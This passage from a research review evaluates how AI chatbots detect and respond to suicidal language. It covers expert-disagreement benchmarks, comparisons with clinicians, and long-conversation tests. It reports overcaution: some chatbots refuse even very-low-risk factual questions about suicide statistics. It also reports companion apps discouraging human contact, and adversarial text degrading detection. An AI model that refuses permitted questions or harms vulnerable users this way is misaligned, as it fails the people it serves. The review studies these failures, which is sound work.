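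Those percentages appear to be shares of the model's 55 errors. The pattern is different across all 208 test memes, where Gemini underestimated the severity of 17% of the ironic memes and 8% of the others, but about 16% of the metaphorical memes and 15% of the rest. Irony may well make the model underestimate severity, but the evidence is too thin to say whether metaphor does.

### VEILED-SH and disagreement among practitioners

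Tan and colleagues built VEILED-SH to test how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of distress in a particular culture. Most of its 10,003 prompts come from online forums in Singapore, and the rest from five public datasets. The researchers removed identifying details from some forum posts and otherwise left them unchanged. Language models rewrote the others as the opening message to a support chatbot, a search query or an answer on an intake form. Two of the researchers checked 270 rewrites and estimated that about 10% did not preserve the severity of the original.

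The benchmark labels each prompt in three ways. *Intent* is what the message expresses: benign language, distress, non-suicidal self-injury or suicidal intent, with levels of severity for the last two. *Function* is why the person might be saying it, such as to get relief, make sense of life or reach someone. *Response* is what a helper should do, such as ask a question, offer support, give advice or direct the person to other help. Separate labels let two practitioners agree that a message is venting but disagree about whether to give advice.

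Three peer-support practitioners and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases. The researchers told all six that there was no right answer and that disagreement was expected. For each case, the researchers measured the overlap between two people as the number of labels both chose divided by the number of different labels chosen by either. If each person chose three labels and two were the same, the overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.507 among the peer supporters and 0.545 among the clinicians.

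The table shows where they disagreed. It uses AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance like kappa but stays stable when a label is very common or very rare.

| Label | Peer supporters | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Distress | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| NSSI | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Offer support | 0.54 | 0.45 |
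| Give advice | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Both groups agreed well on suicidal intent but much less on distress, the label closest to venting. The clinicians could choose several labels per case, so some of their disagreement may be about whether to add "distress" to a case that already had another label. There were also only thirty cases. Still, the results suggest that even trained people don't agree on what counts as venting, which leaves no shared standard for scoring a system.

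Six practitioners could not label all 10,003 prompts, so Tan's team used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to imitate each of them. The model learned from one practitioner's 30 cases, then predicted how that person would label every prompt. On cases held back for testing, the chosen methods had F1 scores of 0.69 for the peer supporters and 0.70 for the clinicians. Copying the labels of the most similar case scored about 0.52.

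The six stand-ins for practitioners each labelled between 7% and 11% of the prompts as suicidal, but the share they labelled as benign ranged from 27% to 55%. A company's system could therefore treat about twice as many messages as harmless, depending on which practitioner it imitated.

The researchers then tested five AI systems on 2,001 of the prompts, chosen to include more of the rare categories. Each system answered each prompt twice, once as a peer supporter and once as a clinician. Three other language models, one of them Gemini 3.5 Flash again, judged whether each reply was appropriate and contained everything a stand-in had recommended. The table gives the percentage of replies that met both conditions, averaged across the judges.

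| System | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 87.2 | 90.5 | 64.8 | 37.0 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 51.4 | 32.9 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 75.9 | 80.8 | 44.0 | 28.6 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.7 | 78.6 | 45.7 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 56.8 |

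Three language models scored each reply on whether it matched what one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had recommended while imitating a person. No practitioner judged the replies. The scores don't measure detection accuracy, because the systems never labelled messages as idiom, venting or suicidal. A warm reply with some advice could match the recommendation in all three cases, so a system could score well on a suicidal message that it had mistaken for ordinary stress.

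The scores also depend on how many kinds of response a stand-in recommended. The one for Clinician 1 recommended about three per message, and the one for Peer 2 fewer than two. GPT 5.6 Terra's score was 25.7 points lower for Peer 3 than for Peer 2, but the gap shrank to 10.7 points when the researchers gave credit for partly complete replies. Tan's team says that practitioners would need to rate the replies before anyone could draw conclusions about clinical safety.

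When a stand-in recommended emotional support, the systems provided it at least 90% of the time, but when it recommended a clarifying question, they asked one in only 60% to 83% of cases. That is a weakness if the message is ambiguous, because a question is often the only way to find out whether "I can't do this anymore" refers to a job or to being alive. A single exchange doesn't show whether the system would ask later, and detecting risk late in a conversation needs separate tests.

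### Dialect, culture and language

Slang can cause errors in both directions. The Singapore experts who reviewed the VEILED-SH labels mentioned "sewer slide", which sounds like "suicide", and "kms", short for "kill myself". A filter that doesn't cover "kms" misses anyone who uses it seriously, but adding the term may flag teenagers who use it as a joke and runners who write about kilometres. Ordinary dialect causes similar problems. In Singapore English, "die die must try" recommends a dish worth any effort.

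VEILED-SH doesn't show whether AI systems make more mistakes with Singaporean speech than with other English, because Tan's team did not compare equivalent messages in both. None of the other tests reports rates of false alarms and misses by dialect. XSTest and DeepSuiMind are only in English. *Lexicography Saves Lives* explores automatic translation of O'Dea's keyword list, but a literal translation of "kill me now" may be an everyday joke in one language and a serious statement in another.

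Error rates could also differ by gender. Qadir and colleagues found that male participants tended to use suicidal language as hyperbole, female participants to discuss other people's experiences, and nonbinary participants to disclose their own. If these patterns hold more widely, a system that mistakes hyperbole for risk would wrongly flag boys more often, and one that misses disclosures would overlook nonbinary teenagers more often.

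Many datasets are too narrow to check such differences. *Before the Labels* (2026) examines ScAN, a dataset of hospital notes about suicide attempts and ideation. In ScAN, 70% of the patients are White and 92% speak English, and no other racial or ethnic group has more than 22 admissions. Even if all 22 were true cases and a system caught 20 of them, its real sensitivity for that group could plausibly be from about 71% to 99%.

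Software built on ScAN also groups cases where the patient's intent was unclear with cases where the patient had no intent. If staff more often record unclear intent for patients whose language they don't share, a model trained this way would learn to treat those patients as safe.

Some evidence from children's emergency visits is encouraging. Edgcomb, Saha and Klomhaus combined structured hospital data with a language model that read the notes, and the AUC was at least 0.90 in all 20 demographic groups examined. Detection was more even across groups than with diagnostic codes and the recorded reason for the visit alone. However, two groups with the same AUC can have different rates of false alarms at the same cut-off. The clinicians who wrote the notes had also already interpreted what the child said, and slang and dialect make that step difficult for a chatbot.

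## Comparisons of models with clinicians on vignettes and transcripts

The most direct way to compare a model with a trained person is to give both the same case. The case is usually a *vignette*, a short description of an invented patient, and the reference label is the clinicians' judgment. A few researchers have used real patients' words instead, and one team compared both the model's and the clinicians' judgments with what the patients reported.

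### Intake answers from real patients

*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) used text from 460 patients of Brightside, an American telehealth company that employed all four researchers. On joining, each patient wrote an average of 50 to 60 words about what they were feeling. They also filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and the company asked anyone who reported suicidal thoughts whether they had made specific plans. Of the 460, 140 reported a plan on joining, 120 first reported one later, and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts.

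Three psychiatrists and three psychologists read only the free text and predicted whether the patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 answered the same question. The researchers then disclosed whether the patient had ever attempted suicide and asked the clinicians and the model again. The table compares patients who had a plan when they joined with those who never had suicidal thoughts.

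| Judge | Information | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (average) | Text | 53% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | Text | 62% | 71% |
| Clinicians (average) | Text and past attempts | 59% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | Text and past attempts | 84% | 51% |
| Simple rule | Flag anyone with a past attempt | 39% | 93% |

(The abstract gives 59% for GPT-4's sensitivity with past attempts, but the counts in the results give 84%.)

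The 200 patients without suicidal thoughts had an average PHQ-9 score of 13.5 out of 27, which usually counts as moderate depression. Specificity here therefore reflects how often a model or clinician mistook distress for suicidal planning, which the tests built on jokes and hints did not measure. Using the text alone, GPT-4 made this mistake with 30% of these patients and the clinicians with 18% on average. The six clinicians' sensitivity ranged from 32% to 66% and their specificity from 69% to 95%. GPT-4's specificity of 70% was near the bottom of that range.

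Information about past attempts helped the clinicians but raised GPT-4's false alarms from 59 to 98. The researchers added one sentence to each text, either "I have attempted suicide before" or "I have never attempted suicide before". Only 14 of the 200 patients had made an attempt, so at least 25 of the new false alarms were for people whose text said they had never attempted suicide. GPT-4 may have been reacting to the word "suicide" regardless of what the sentence meant, as a keyword filter would.

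The text probably contained no sign of many of the plans that the judges missed. GPT-4 found an explicit mention of suicide or self-harm in only 38 of the 140 answers from patients who had a plan, and all six clinicians predicted "no" for 22 of those patients. The task was easier than real triage in one respect, because nobody in the comparison had suicidal thoughts without a plan when they joined. Of the people compared, 41% had a plan. If only 1% did, about 2% of GPT-4's text-only flags and about 3% of the clinicians' flags would be correct.

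### Errors in both directions on graded cases

Models sometimes overrate severity and sometimes underrate it, depending on the model version and the prompt. The first comparisons, in 2023, used vignettes about people who felt isolated or felt like a burden to others. The review *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection* reports that GPT-3.5 put the risk of a suicide attempt at only the 5th percentile of professionals' ratings. A few months later, GPT-4's ratings of that risk matched the professionals'. But Levkovich and Elyoseph, in *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (2023), found that GPT-4 rated suicidal thoughts as more likely than the professionals did in every version of the vignette.

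Later models also tended to overrate milder cases. Lauderdale and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk*, gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini four vignettes about American veterans and the table of risk levels that the veterans' health service uses. Each model rated each veteran ten times in July 2024, on a scale from 1 to 9. In an earlier study, 42 mental health providers had rated the same vignettes. For the veteran in the least immediate danger, the models' average rating was 7.6 and the providers' was 5.8. For the veteran in the most danger, the models' average was 8.2 and the providers' was 8.7, which left almost no room on the scale to overrate him.

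GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for all four veterans every time, so its advice did not distinguish between them. Across the three models, treatment recommendations followed the ratings of long-term risk and were almost unrelated to the ratings of immediate danger, although the decision to hospitalize someone should depend more on immediate danger.

Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, found a similar upward shift on 125 invented journal entries. Five clinicians and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, graded the entries, and the researchers combined the models' answers into a consensus. The clinicians' consensus was "no risk" for 55 entries and "low risk" for 20, while the models' was "no risk" for 31 and "low risk" for 40. This difference matters little if a low rating has no consequences.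 The combined models agreed with the clinicians on whether someone should intervene (a rating of moderate or high) for 92% of entries, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's specificity was only 47%.

The opposite error appeared in real conversations from krisenchat, a German text line for people up to 25. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts from 100 female users aged 14 to 25, 25 at each of four risk levels. Four counsellors trained in psychology had checked each transcript for 16 risk factors, including hopelessness, a suicide plan and earlier attempts. A points system converted these factors into a risk level. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, screened the transcripts for the same 16 factors.

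The researchers tried three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second added examples of correct answers, and the third asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows the experts' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) and the model's results with the first two prompts. Sensitivity at each level is the share of users at that level whom the model placed there.

| Risk level | Agreement among experts | Question only: sensitivity / specificity | With examples: sensitivity / specificity |
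|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 93% / 49% | 50% / 92% |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 25% / 63% | 42% / 67% |
| High | 0.63 | 5% / 93% | 48% / 70% |
| Very high | 0.76 | 6% / 100% | 31% / 92% |

When prompted with only the question, Mixtral placed about nine in ten users in the two lower risk levels and missed nearly everyone at high or very high risk. Adding examples to the prompt corrected much of this, but the model still identified fewer than a third of the users at very high risk. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did no better, and some of the reasoning contradicted itself. In one case, the model wrote that the user had confirmed a suicide plan and then concluded that she expressed no current suicidal ideation.

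Thomas and colleagues also calculated a corrected coefficient of agreement between the model and the experts. For very high risk, it was 0.75 even with the prompt that missed 94% of the users in that category, so the sensitivity figures better show how well the model would identify users at risk.

These results are weak evidence about current models. Mixtral is old, and the researchers ran a compressed copy and gave it only five passages from each transcript. Users at very high risk had sent a median of 370 messages, compared with 74 for those at low risk, so the passages probably left out more of what the users at very high risk had written.

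*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review published in June 2026, concludes that models systematically underestimated severity in every study it covers. This contradicts the review's own account of the veteran vignettes, in which the models overrated the mildest case. A company that made its chatbot more cautious to correct for underestimation could make this overrating worse.

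In a newer pilot study, *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 vignettes, divided equally among non-suicidal distress, ideation without a plan, and imminent risk. They examined the content of its replies instead of asking it to grade the risk. Gemini suggested coping skills only for non-suicidal distress, and it acknowledged risk and gave crisis resources more often as the danger rose. But it failed to recognise suicidal thoughts in an ambiguous vignette that only implied them. Keskin and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for handling crises without supervision.

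*Comparing ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Adolescent Psychiatric Emergencies* (2026) evaluated both models' risk assessments and treatment advice for adolescents who had come to an emergency department. All the patients had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide, so the study can test how the models grade suicide risk but not how often they mistake joking or venting for it.

### Judging replies and questions

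Some researchers have asked models to judge what a helper should say. The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a test used in training professionals, contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. In one item, the patient says that nobody cares whether they live or die. One reply reflects how isolated the patient seems to feel, and the other asks why they think so. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better.

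In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three models in mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. In earlier studies, American counsellors had scored 41.0 after training, doctoral students in clinical psychology 45.4, and Italian psychiatrists 55.7.

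All three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. McBain and colleagues call this an upward bias, but this does not mean that the models overestimated the patients' risk. For ChatGPT, the bias adds up to about 41.5 points over the 48 replies, nearly all of its score of 45.7. Its ratings correlated strongly with the experts' (0.93), so it mostly ranked the replies correctly but rated them too leniently.

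Detailed instructions may reduce that leniency. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had GPT-4o grade chatbots' replies using written criteria and compared its grades with individual clinicians' grades. In 1,350 comparisons, GPT-4o accepted a reply that a clinician considered potentially very harmful 61 times and made the reverse error 53 times. However, the replies differed from those in the SIRI-2, so the criteria may not explain the better balance.

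McBain, who works at the research organisation RAND, also led a study of whether chatbots answer questions about suicide. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated 30 questions from very low to very high risk. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*, they rated how likely someone was to use the answer to enable suicide. They did not assess the person asking, and a student writing an essay could send the same question as a person in danger.

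The researchers put each question 100 times to ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots always declined the very-high-risk ones. Between these extremes, answer rates did not fall steadily as the clinicians' risk ratings rose. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk questions 73% of the time. McBain said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that answers to intermediate-risk questions also varied significantly between platforms. Gemini was much less likely to answer than the other two, and declined even to say which American state has the highest suicide rate.

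*Beyond Simulations*, the audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. The table gives the average percentage of direct answers at each level.

| Model | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 89 | 62 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 93 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 92 | 66 | 56 | under 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 63 | 69 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
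| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 65 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36 | 55 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Ash | 5 | 27 | 18 | 0 | under 1 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 followed the clinicians' order at all five levels, so models do not always confuse the middle levels. But GPT-5.1 answered more high-risk than medium-risk questions, as the older ChatGPT had. The high-risk group has only five questions, so one or two can change the result considerably. GPT-5.1's 14% answer rate at the highest level comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered 81% of the time.

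Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes Ash, and they present its low rate of direct answers as a strength. That may be true for high-risk questions, but Ash directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky, and a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a statistic.

Kimi, Gemini, DeepSeek and Ash all answered fewer very-low-risk questions than low-risk ones. Keywords may explain this, because a harmless request for a suicide statistic contains the word "suicide", while a riskier question can be about buying an everyday object. The RAND researchers suggested a similar explanation for their own results, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*.

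### Why intermediate risk is harder to grade

Good results at the extremes of a scale can come partly from the scale itself, because a rater can err in only one direction there. Suppose a rater places 20% of cases one level too high and another 20% one level too low, where the scale allows. On a four-level scale, the rater is right about 80% of the cases at each end and 60% of those in the middle.

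Vague borders between levels make this worse. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* criticises many datasets for mixing ideation, intent and behaviour in the same label. Even with a precise rule, one error can change a user's level. In the krisenchat study, "high" meant 9 to 11 points, and hopelessness was worth 3 points. A model that missed only hopelessness in a high-risk user would always grade her as moderate. The four experts agreed only moderately about who was hopeless (alpha = 0.62), and Mixtral agreed with them less (0.24 to 0.42).

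Cautious training would lead models to overrate risk, so it can explain only some of these results. Many models did overrate risk, including those that rated the least endangered veteran too high. The OpenAI moderation service that Krishnan and colleagues tested also overused the most severe level, with an F1 of 0.71 for that level but only 0.18 for ideation. However, caution can't explain why Mixtral graded high-risk users as low-risk, or why GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to most high-risk questions.

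Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the experts' own uncertainty. The 42 providers' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 points for the veteran in the most danger and 1.7 for the mildest case. Holley and colleagues asked their clinicians how confident they were in each rating. Agreement on the exact level was perfect for the 21 entries with high average confidence (kappa = 1.0) and close to chance for the 42 with low confidence (0.12). The combined models' agreement with the clinicians about whether to intervene was also lower for the low-confidence entries, at 83% compared with 100%. When clinicians disagree this much, a model that differs from their consensus may not be wrong.

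But expert disagreement does not fully explain Mixtral's difficulty with moderate risk. The krisenchat experts agreed about as well on moderate risk as on high risk, yet when Mixtral was given examples, its corrected agreement with them was 0.33 for moderate risk and 0.53 for high risk.

### Agreement among experts as a ceiling

If experts disagree, a model can't match all of them. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each expert independently judges whether a reply is acceptable and is right 85% of the time. Two experts will then agree on about 75% of replies (0.85² + 0.15²), and a model that is always right will match any one expert on 85%. A model that matched one clinician much more often than that would be reproducing some of that clinician's mistakes.

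Agreement of 71% to 77% looks weaker after correcting for chance. Agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.48 if clinicians accept half of all replies, but only 0.19 if they accept 80%.

Experts agreed even less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), in which three psychiatrists used a shared guide to rate 360 model replies on eight qualities. Their intraclass correlation, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because they differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, so adding raters would not remove the disagreement. The practitioners who labelled cases for VEILED-SH agreed well about suicidal intent, so experts may find it easier to recognise danger than to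 agree on a response.

When experts disagree, researchers often score a model against the experts' consensus, but this can make the model look better than the experts. *K-Bench* (September 2026) uses a language model to grade mental-health conversations. The model agreed with the clinicians' consensus on the severity of risk 82.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other 75.3% of the time. For suicide alone, the model agreed with the consensus 77.5% of the time.

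These comparisons differ because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. In the earlier example, where every expert is right 85% of the time, an equally accurate model would agree with the majority of three experts on about 81% of cases. Most of a gap like the one in *K-Bench* could therefore appear even if the model were no better than a single clinician.

Scoring the model and individual clinicians against the same separate panel is fairer. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, published in July 2026, did this with GPT-5.1 and 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. Both assessed simulated interviews with patients who had depression, mania or schizophrenia, and three expert trainers set the correct answers. GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time and scored higher than about 64% of the clinicians, although it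 had only transcripts and they had video. The study tested assessment of general symptoms, not suicide risk, but the result makes it doubtful that the weaknesses of GPT-4 or Mixtral still apply to newer models.

### What a match with clinicians leaves open

The hospital follow-up studies found that clinicians are poor at predicting suicide attempts, so a model could match them perfectly and still be poor at it. In Lee and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4's sensitivity from the text was 46% for the 120 patients who reported a plan only after joining, and the clinicians' was 40%. All six clinicians gave the same answer for 48 of these patients and were wrong about 36, so a model that matched them would have missed those 36. The task was to predict whether a patient would later report a plan, not whether they would attempt suicide.

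Vignettes also make both models and clinicians look better than they would be with real messages. Whoever writes a vignette chooses the facts that matter and includes them. The description of the veteran in most danger includes his homelessness, hospital stays, earlier attempts, current suicidal thoughts and access to guns. A chatbot user might mention one of these, or none. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* began with real people's accounts of suicidal crises and self-harm, but standardised their structure and length before showing them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. That makes comparisons fairer but leaves less of the rambling and omission that make real messages hard to read. Another problem is that models may have been trained on well-known tests. The SIRI-2 dates from 1997, and the veteran vignettes are online.

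The size of the advantage is hard to measure, but two results give a rough idea. OpenAI's models had a combined sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91% on the invented journal entries, while GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 71% on the real intake answers. A language model had written the journal entries to a specified severity of suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians who set the reference labels read the same text as the models. The Brightside patients wrote whatever they liked, and the reference labels came from their own answers to a direct question. In practice a clinician would have asked that question before making a judgement, but neither GPT-4 nor the six clinicians could ask it.

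## Experiments on long conversations, simulated users and instructions

A chatbot in use can ask what a user means, and earlier messages often make an ambiguous one clear. After an hour's work on a job application, "I'm done. Thanks for all your help" probably means that the letter is finished. The same message is much more worrying from someone who wrote twenty minutes earlier that their family would be better off without them.

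Earlier messages can also mislead a model, since a bleak remark may look like a joke after forty turns of banter. The model may also fail to apply an instruction it received much earlier in the conversation.

### Earlier messages as evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 scripts of five user messages each for *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. In eight scripts, the user moved from general distress to acute suicide risk, sometimes openly and sometimes through hints or contradictions. In the other four, the user grew more upset but never suicidal.

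The researchers gave the scripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They gave each chatbot every script in three forms: one message at a time in a fresh chat, all the messages so far in a single prompt, and an ordinary conversation that included the chatbot's own replies. They counted help as "timely" if the chatbot recommended suitable real-world support by the latest turn that three experts considered acceptable.

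| Outcome | Latest message only | All messages in one prompt | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave timely help | 42% | 88% | 50% |
| Recognised suicide risk | 65% | 85% | 71% |
| Asked directly about safety | 48% | 73% | 56% |
| Saw suicide risk in a user who was only distressed | 12% | 22% | 18% |

The last row shows how often chatbots mistook venting for suicide risk, which is rarely measured directly. When the chatbots saw all the messages together, they were better at recognising real risk, but these false alarms also rose from 7 to 13 out of 60 replies. The percentages are rough because they are based on only four scripts.

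In an ordinary conversation, the chatbots had the same user messages as in the single prompt, but on average they gave timely help only slightly more often than with the latest message alone. Out of eight scripts, ChatGPT succeeded on one more in conversation than with the single prompt, Gemini on three fewer and Doubao on seven fewer. The single prompt also told the chatbots to consider everything the user had written, which may explain much of its advantage.

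### Detection after hundreds of turns

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested much longer conversations. They inserted 400 statements, which clinicians had judged to show suicidal ideation or not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Each statement came after 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then did the same yes-or-no task. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan before running it.

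F1 fell in every family of models as the conversations grew longer. Larger and newer models scored higher but also declined. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. Replacing one of those eight with a clinician would therefore probably make classification worse at that length.

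F1 doesn't show whether the models missed more ideation, raised more false alarms or did both, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower a cut-off.

The researchers also tested 12 of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. F1 declined, and the decline depended on both the length and the content of the preceding conversation. It was largest after adversarial text, which is written to weaken a model's safeguards.

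Repeating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy conversations, recovering 89% of what the models had lost. After adversarial text, it raised F1 by a median of 0.08 and recovered 38%. These medians imply original losses of roughly 0.13 in the therapy conversations and 0.21 after adversarial text. Much of the decline in therapy conversations therefore seems to come from models no longer following the instructions, since they could classify the same statements once the instructions were repeated.

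A separate classifier that receives its instructions again at every check should be less prone to this problem than a chat model that received them only at the start. Reminders can't restore facts that are no longer in a model's context, which is one reason for OpenAI to test summaries of earlier conversations.

Kalinich's team inserted each statement into a conversation it did not come from, so the earlier turns could distract a reader but would rarely clarify what the statement meant. In Liu's scripts, the earlier messages were evidence about the same user. The clinicians' steady score therefore shows that they resist distraction, but not how well they would connect a hint at turn 20 with another at turn 180.

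### VERA-MH's simulated users and automated judge

Clinicians can't read thousands of conversations each time a company releases a model, so researchers have automated both the user and the scoring. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test from Spring Health, an American mental-health company. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 character descriptions. Thirty characters are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium, 30 at low and ten at none. They also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and *disclosure style*, or how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts.

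The team recommends two conversations per character, each up to 30 turns long. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team now instructs simulated users to write as their character would and to leave if the chatbot stops being useful.

A second language model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot:

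- detected possible risk
- asked the user about it
- guided the user to human help
- was supportive
- respected the limits of what an AI should do

Within each area, the judge checks for the most serious faults first, and the first fault it finds decides the grade. The possible grades are best practice, suboptimal and high potential for harm. Developers can see which question led to a bad grade, and this is more useful than a score alone.

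VERA-MH treats a missed sign of risk as potentially very harmful, but a false alarm as suboptimal. It also measures false alarms imprecisely, because its ten harmless characters provide only 20 conversations. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in those 20 could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Belli and colleagues warn against using the detection grade on its own as a measure of accuracy.

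*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared the judge, GPT-4o, with clinicians, using an earlier version with ten characters and 90 conversations. Three clinicians graded each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha). GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. With GPT-4o added as another rater, agreement was 0.76, so it was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other.

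That is a good result for an automated judge, with some reservations. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together, which may have made them agree more than outsiders would. The four models tested as judges caught 77% to 85% of the grades that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the consensus less on conversations with Gemini 3 (0.71) than on those with GPT-4o itself (0.92). The other judges showed a similar pattern, so the gap probably isn't explained by GPT-4o favouring its own replies.

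### Recognising risk and responding well

A chatbot can recognise that someone may be suicidal and still respond badly. It might give a helpline number and change the subject, or offer sympathy without asking whether the person is safe. GPT-4o gave half of VERA-MH's 90 validation conversations the worst grade for confirming risk, because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger.

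Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with the public versions of chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika, two companion apps that people use for friendship or romance. An automated judge marked whether each reply recognised the user's risk and, separately, whether it contained any of nine harmful behaviours, such as discouraging human contact or agreeing with harmful beliefs.

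The companion apps averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, and the general chatbots averaged 5.0. Among the general chatbots, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0. These counts depend on how well GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used but not its judgements, and only four of them accepted the definition of "early signs" of risk, the level next to ordinary distress.

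For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and earlier self-injury. The participants put the messages into their own words and assessed 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model whose training data is public.

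The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support. But only 14% of its replies invited the user to keep talking about the problem, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 5% on average and 0.8% at the seventh turn. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and think it could make a user feel dismissed.

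Each turn added another risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of more disclosures. It also tested only one model, which performs about as well as GPT-4o mini. Newer chatbots seem to fail in almost the opposite way.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. As soon as a reply contained no such suggestion, the user changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but their responses to refusals differed greatly. The table shows six of the chatbots.

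| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43% | 98% | 34% |
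| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 19% | 84% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 76% |

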